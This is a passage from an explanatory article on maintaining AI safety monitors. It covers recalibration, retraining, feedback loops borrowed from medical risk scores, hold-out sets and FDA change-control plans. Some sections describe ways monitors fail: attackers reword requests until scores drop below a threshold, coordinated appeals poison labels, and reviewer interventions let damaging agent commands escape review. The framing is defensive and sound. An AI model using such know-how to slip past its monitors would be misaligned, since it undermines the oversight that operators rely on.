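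Waiting to recalibrate also has a drawback, because the monitor keeps raising extra false alarms in the meantime. At the bank in the earlier example, the miscalibrated monitor flagged 3.1% of harmless requests instead of 1%. If the bank's customers send a million harmless requests a day, each day of investigation adds about 21,000 false alarms. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that time, data and expertise may be short, and they do not oppose recalibration once someone has looked into the cause.

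Moving the threshold while continuing to investigate is a reasonable stopgap if an audit shows that the monitor still ranks cases well, and if the operator stores the original scores and sets a date when the change expires unless renewed. The operator can restore the old threshold in minutes, but that won't undo the harm done by attacks that got through in the meantime.

### Changed labels and temporary surges

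The pathology problem can arise in an AI company's own audits. Suppose one contractor labelled a monitor's training data and another labels the audit. The second contractor marks questions about medicine doses as harmful, but the first did not. The audit then contains twice as many harmful cases as the monitor predicted, so the fitted intercept is well above 0. Adding it would raise every request's score, even though only the labels for dosage questions have changed.

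If the second contractor misread the policy, the company should correct the labels and leave the monitor alone. If the company did change its policy, it needs to add the new rule to the written policy the monitor reads, or retrain the monitor if it doesn't read one. If the stricter rule applies only to a service for children, the company needs two versions.

A temporary surge is like the case where Hospital B is about to change its method. Suppose a weekend hacking contest raises the share of harmful requests from 1% to 5%, and the operator correctly adds 1.65 to every log-odds score. If the correction stays in place after the base rate returns to 1% on Monday, a threshold of 0.10 flags any request whose true chance of being harmful is above about 2%, and the monitor raises more than three times as many false alarms as before the contest.

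### Data that the monitor has changed

An operator who investigates carefully may still fit the next update to misleading data, because the monitor's flags can determine which cases people review. The monitor in the first section flagged 80 of 100 harmful cases and 99 of 9,900 harmless ones. If people review only those 179 flagged cases and the operator assumes the rest were harmless, measured recall is 100%, and the 20 missed attacks enter the next training set labeled harmless. If the operator instead discards the unreviewed cases, the training set is 45% harmful and contains none of the attacks that the monitor misses.

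Content moderation on social media often works this way. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes review queues made up largely of posts that users reported or a classifier flagged. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) treats the choice of what to review as a trade-off. Skipping a review saves a moderator's time, but the system learns nothing from that post.

In medicine, successful treatment prevents the outcome that a model predicted. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with flu vaccination. A model predicts a high risk from flu, so most people get vaccinated and few fall ill. A new model fitted to that year's data predicts little risk, so vaccination appears unnecessary.

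They studied what happens when analysts repeat this kind of update. Let *h*(*z*) be the share of patients who fall ill after doctors act on a score of *z*. A higher score leads to more treatment, so *h* falls as *z* rises. Each new score equals *h* of the previous one. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, discuss a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. Suppose many patients are like this, and doctors treat a share of them equal to the score. Then

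*h*(*z*) = 0.5(1 − *z*) + 0.1*z* = 0.5 − 0.4*z*.

The first score is 0.50, so half the patients get treatment and 30% fall ill. Recalibration then lowers the score to 0.30. Fewer patients get treatment and 38% fall ill, so the next score is 0.38. The scores settle at about 0.36, where they correctly predict the illness rate that results from using them. But 36% of patients now fall ill, compared with 30% under the first score.

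Liley and colleagues prove that the scores may never settle. If doctors respond strongly enough that *h* has a slope of −1 or steeper where the score and the outcome agree, the scores end up alternating between two values. In an extreme case, doctors treat everyone who scores above 0.20. The first score is 0.50, so they treat everyone, and the next score is 0.10. They then treat nobody, and the score returns to 0.50. Liley and colleagues also give an example in which a better method of fitting the model makes it perform worse.

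The simulations by Vaid and colleagues, mentioned earlier, estimate the size of the problem using records from hospitals in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Mortality model retrained once after use | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| New mortality model built after a kidney-injury model was in use | 8% to 15% of its specificity |
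| Both models in use at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

In the second scenario, the use of one model damages the data for another. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent a later death, so the records no longer show the usual link between a patient's condition and the outcome. The scenarios are simulated, and the loss in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors act on the scores and how well the treatments work. A similar problem could arise if a company trained an output monitor on traffic from which an input filter had removed most attacks. If the company later removed the filter, the output monitor would receive attacks that were rare in its training data.

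Recalibration is no safer than retraining when human reviewers' interventions change the outcomes in the logs. Suppose 1,000 agent commands each score 0.30, and 300 of them would do damage. Reviewers stop 200 of the damaging ones, so the logs record damage in only 100 cases. Recalibrating to the logs lowers the score to 0.10. If the threshold for review is 0.20, the next 1,000 similar commands run without review, including all 300 damaging ones. The next recalibration raises the score back to 0.30, and the cycle repeats.

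AI monitors have one advantage over medicine when the question is whether a request breaks a policy, because a person can usually label the request from its text even if the monitor blocked it. Labeling a blocked case is harder when the label depends on what would have happened next, as it does for an agent's command, or on an answer the model never wrote.

### Cases that the monitor does not influence

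Liley and colleagues propose three remedies. Analysts can model the effects of treatment explicitly, which requires good records of who received it. They can specify in advance how doctors should respond to each score. Or they can keep a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues develop the hold-out idea using ASPRE, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Women with high scores can take aspirin, which lowers their risk. A score refitted on all women would therefore underestimate the danger to those who most need aspirin. Instead, a randomly chosen hold-out group would receive standard care without a score, and analysts would fit the next version to that group. Women who received a score but took no aspirin are not a good substitute, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

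The hold-out group does not benefit from the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that using a hold-out group can still be the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm to that group, while a biased update affects everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from using hold-out sets grows in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients therefore means four times as much harm from hold-out sets, but eight times as much from a score with a lasting error.

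An AI company can't let suspected weapons requests through just to get unbiased labels, but it usually doesn't have to. Reviewers can label a random sample of passed and blocked requests without seeing the monitor's verdict. Sampling by score works even with a poor monitor, since, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out, a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The operator can run a random sample of an agent's blocked commands in an isolated copy of the system and record the damage. Where mistakes do little harm, as with mild spam, the operator can let a small random share of flagged cases through.

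### Users who respond to the repair

A random sample reflects the traffic at the time the operator drew it, and attackers may change their requests after a repair. Suppose most missed attacks score between 0.30 and 0.50, and the operator lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30. The new threshold catches nearly all of those attacks in last month's cases. But attackers who notice the refusals can keep rewording their requests until the scores fall below 0.30. The monitor still uses the same features, so whatever lowered the scores before may lower them further.

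Recall on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to a persistent attacker's chances. If each rewording has a 5% chance of getting past the monitor, independently of the others, someone who tries 50 has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the miss rate to 2.5% reduces that chance only to 72%. Retraining may force attackers to start their search again, but they can search against the new monitor too.

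An operator cannot estimate the size of this kind of change once and correct for it, because the size is not fixed. A more realistic test is to have people attack the repaired monitor repeatedly and record how many attempts they need to get past it. Limiting repeated attempts and reviewing whole accounts can also help, because a long run of refused variations is evidence of an attack.

### Averages that hide a failing group

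Adding the same constant to all scores can spoil those that were correct. Suppose a monitor predicts that 900 of 90,000 ordinary requests and 100 of 10,000 requests written as code are harmful. The true numbers are 900 and 500. The operator sees only the totals, 1,000 predicted and 1,400 actual, and adds a constant that raises the predictions in both groups by 40%. The predicted total is now right, but the prediction for ordinary requests is too high, at 1,260 instead of 900, and the prediction for code is still too low, at 140 instead of 500.

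The subgroup measures described earlier would show this, and the operator could fit a separate constant for code. But a constant for a group of people treats group membership as evidence. Swaminathan and colleagues criticise studies that recalibrated a heart-disease model for different ethnic groups without discussing why the predictions had been wrong. If labellers wrongly mark harmless messages in one dialect as abusive, a constant fitted to their labels will build the mistake into the monitor.

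### What retraining can break

Retraining can damage parts of a monitor that still work. Fine-tuning on new cases may weaken what a classifier learned from old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports a safety classifier's F1 scores on seven test sets at several points in its second phase of training. Between the first and last of these points, the average rose from 0.774 to 0.783 and four of the seven scores improved. The score fell from 0.986 to 0.978 for personal information and from 0.303 to 0.287 for toxic content. Both drops are small and could be partly chance, but the rising average would also have hidden a larger one.

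Language models that answer users have shown larger losses. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that these models often lose safe behaviour after fine-tuning on harmless data. Adding well-chosen safety examples reduced harmful outputs by up to 41% with 0.05% more training data, or 10 examples for a training set of 20,000. They chose examples that covered many kinds of harm and considered whether the model refused or complied. Training order can matter too. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training on an ordinary task harmed safety more when it came after safety training than before it.

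Text monitors such as Llama Guard are also language models, so they may forget in the same way, although these results don't measure how much. The precautions described earlier, mixing in old attacks (replay) and keeping new weights near the old ones, protect against this with little extra effort.

The new labels may also be wrong. Piet and colleagues found that self-training can teach a monitor to repeat its own mistakes. Attackers may also be able to add mistakes on purpose. If a company treats user appeals as labels, a group of accounts could appeal correct refusals until the next version allows those requests. A threshold set on harmless traffic is less exposed to false labels than thousands of weights are, but they can shift it too.

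### Checks before release

Before release, an operator should test a repaired monitor on cases that nobody used to build or choose it. Repeated use makes a test set less reliable, even if it never enters the training data. Suppose an operator compares 20 versions on the same 100 harmful cases. If every version has a true recall of 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, the highest-scoring one will appear to have a recall of about 87%.

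The test should include old attacks as well as new ones, with separate results for each type. It should compare the new monitor with both the original and the version it replaces. If each update is allowed to lose 2 points of recall against the previous version, ten updates can lower recall from 80% to 60% without failing a test. The test set must also contain enough harmful cases to support a decision, which RCV's acceptance gate lacked.

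The new monitor can then run silently on live traffic, scoring each case while the old monitor still makes the decisions. This lets the operator measure the real flag rate and collect the cases where the two monitors disagree for people to review. A silent run can't show how users will react to new refusals, so the operator can test that by letting the new monitor make the decisions for a small random share of accounts and comparing them with the rest.

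The operator also needs to be able to roll back to the old version. A threshold or calibration map works only with the weights it was fitted to, so the operator has to store them together. If the company has replaced the model being monitored since the last release, restoring an old probe alone may make things worse.

### Updates specified in advance

Medical regulators have turned many of these checks into a formal plan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before they are sold, and a significant change usually requires a new application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how the maker of an AI device can describe future updates in its original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those updates without applying again.

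The plan has three parts, which list the specific changes, describe how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives detailed recommendations for each part. Developers should have no access to the test data, and a maker that reuses a test set should explain how it will prevent developers from learning too much about it. The maker should state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift, and compare each new version with the original and the latest one.

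The maker also sets acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails them, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. It may test again only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. The 2024 text also includes questions about high-risk subgroups, tampering with training data, and criteria for returning to an earlier version. A plan can cover corrections for individual hospitals, but it can't change the device's intended use. A change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

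Other regulators are adopting the approach. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (IMDRF, 2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, has the same three parts and calls for numerical acceptance criteria that are clinically meaningful and suited to the risk. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA also plans to finalise broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use and to draft guidance on generative AI.

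These plans alone don't solve the problem of data that a model has changed. For this reason, Liley and colleagues called an early FDA proposal for such updates potentially seriously flawed. A new version can pass a test on held-out data and still underestimate risk if patients in that test were treated because of the old version's scores. The plan therefore has to include a source of cases that the model's scores haven't affected.

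The FDA guidance applies to medical devices, but an AI company could write a similar plan for a monitor. The plan might let software move the threshold by up to 0.5 in log-odds to keep false positives at 1%, and require an audit of recall before larger moves. It might also let engineers refit the probe on its existing inputs if the new version passes tests on old and recent attacks, and require a full safety review for a new kind of input or a change in policy.
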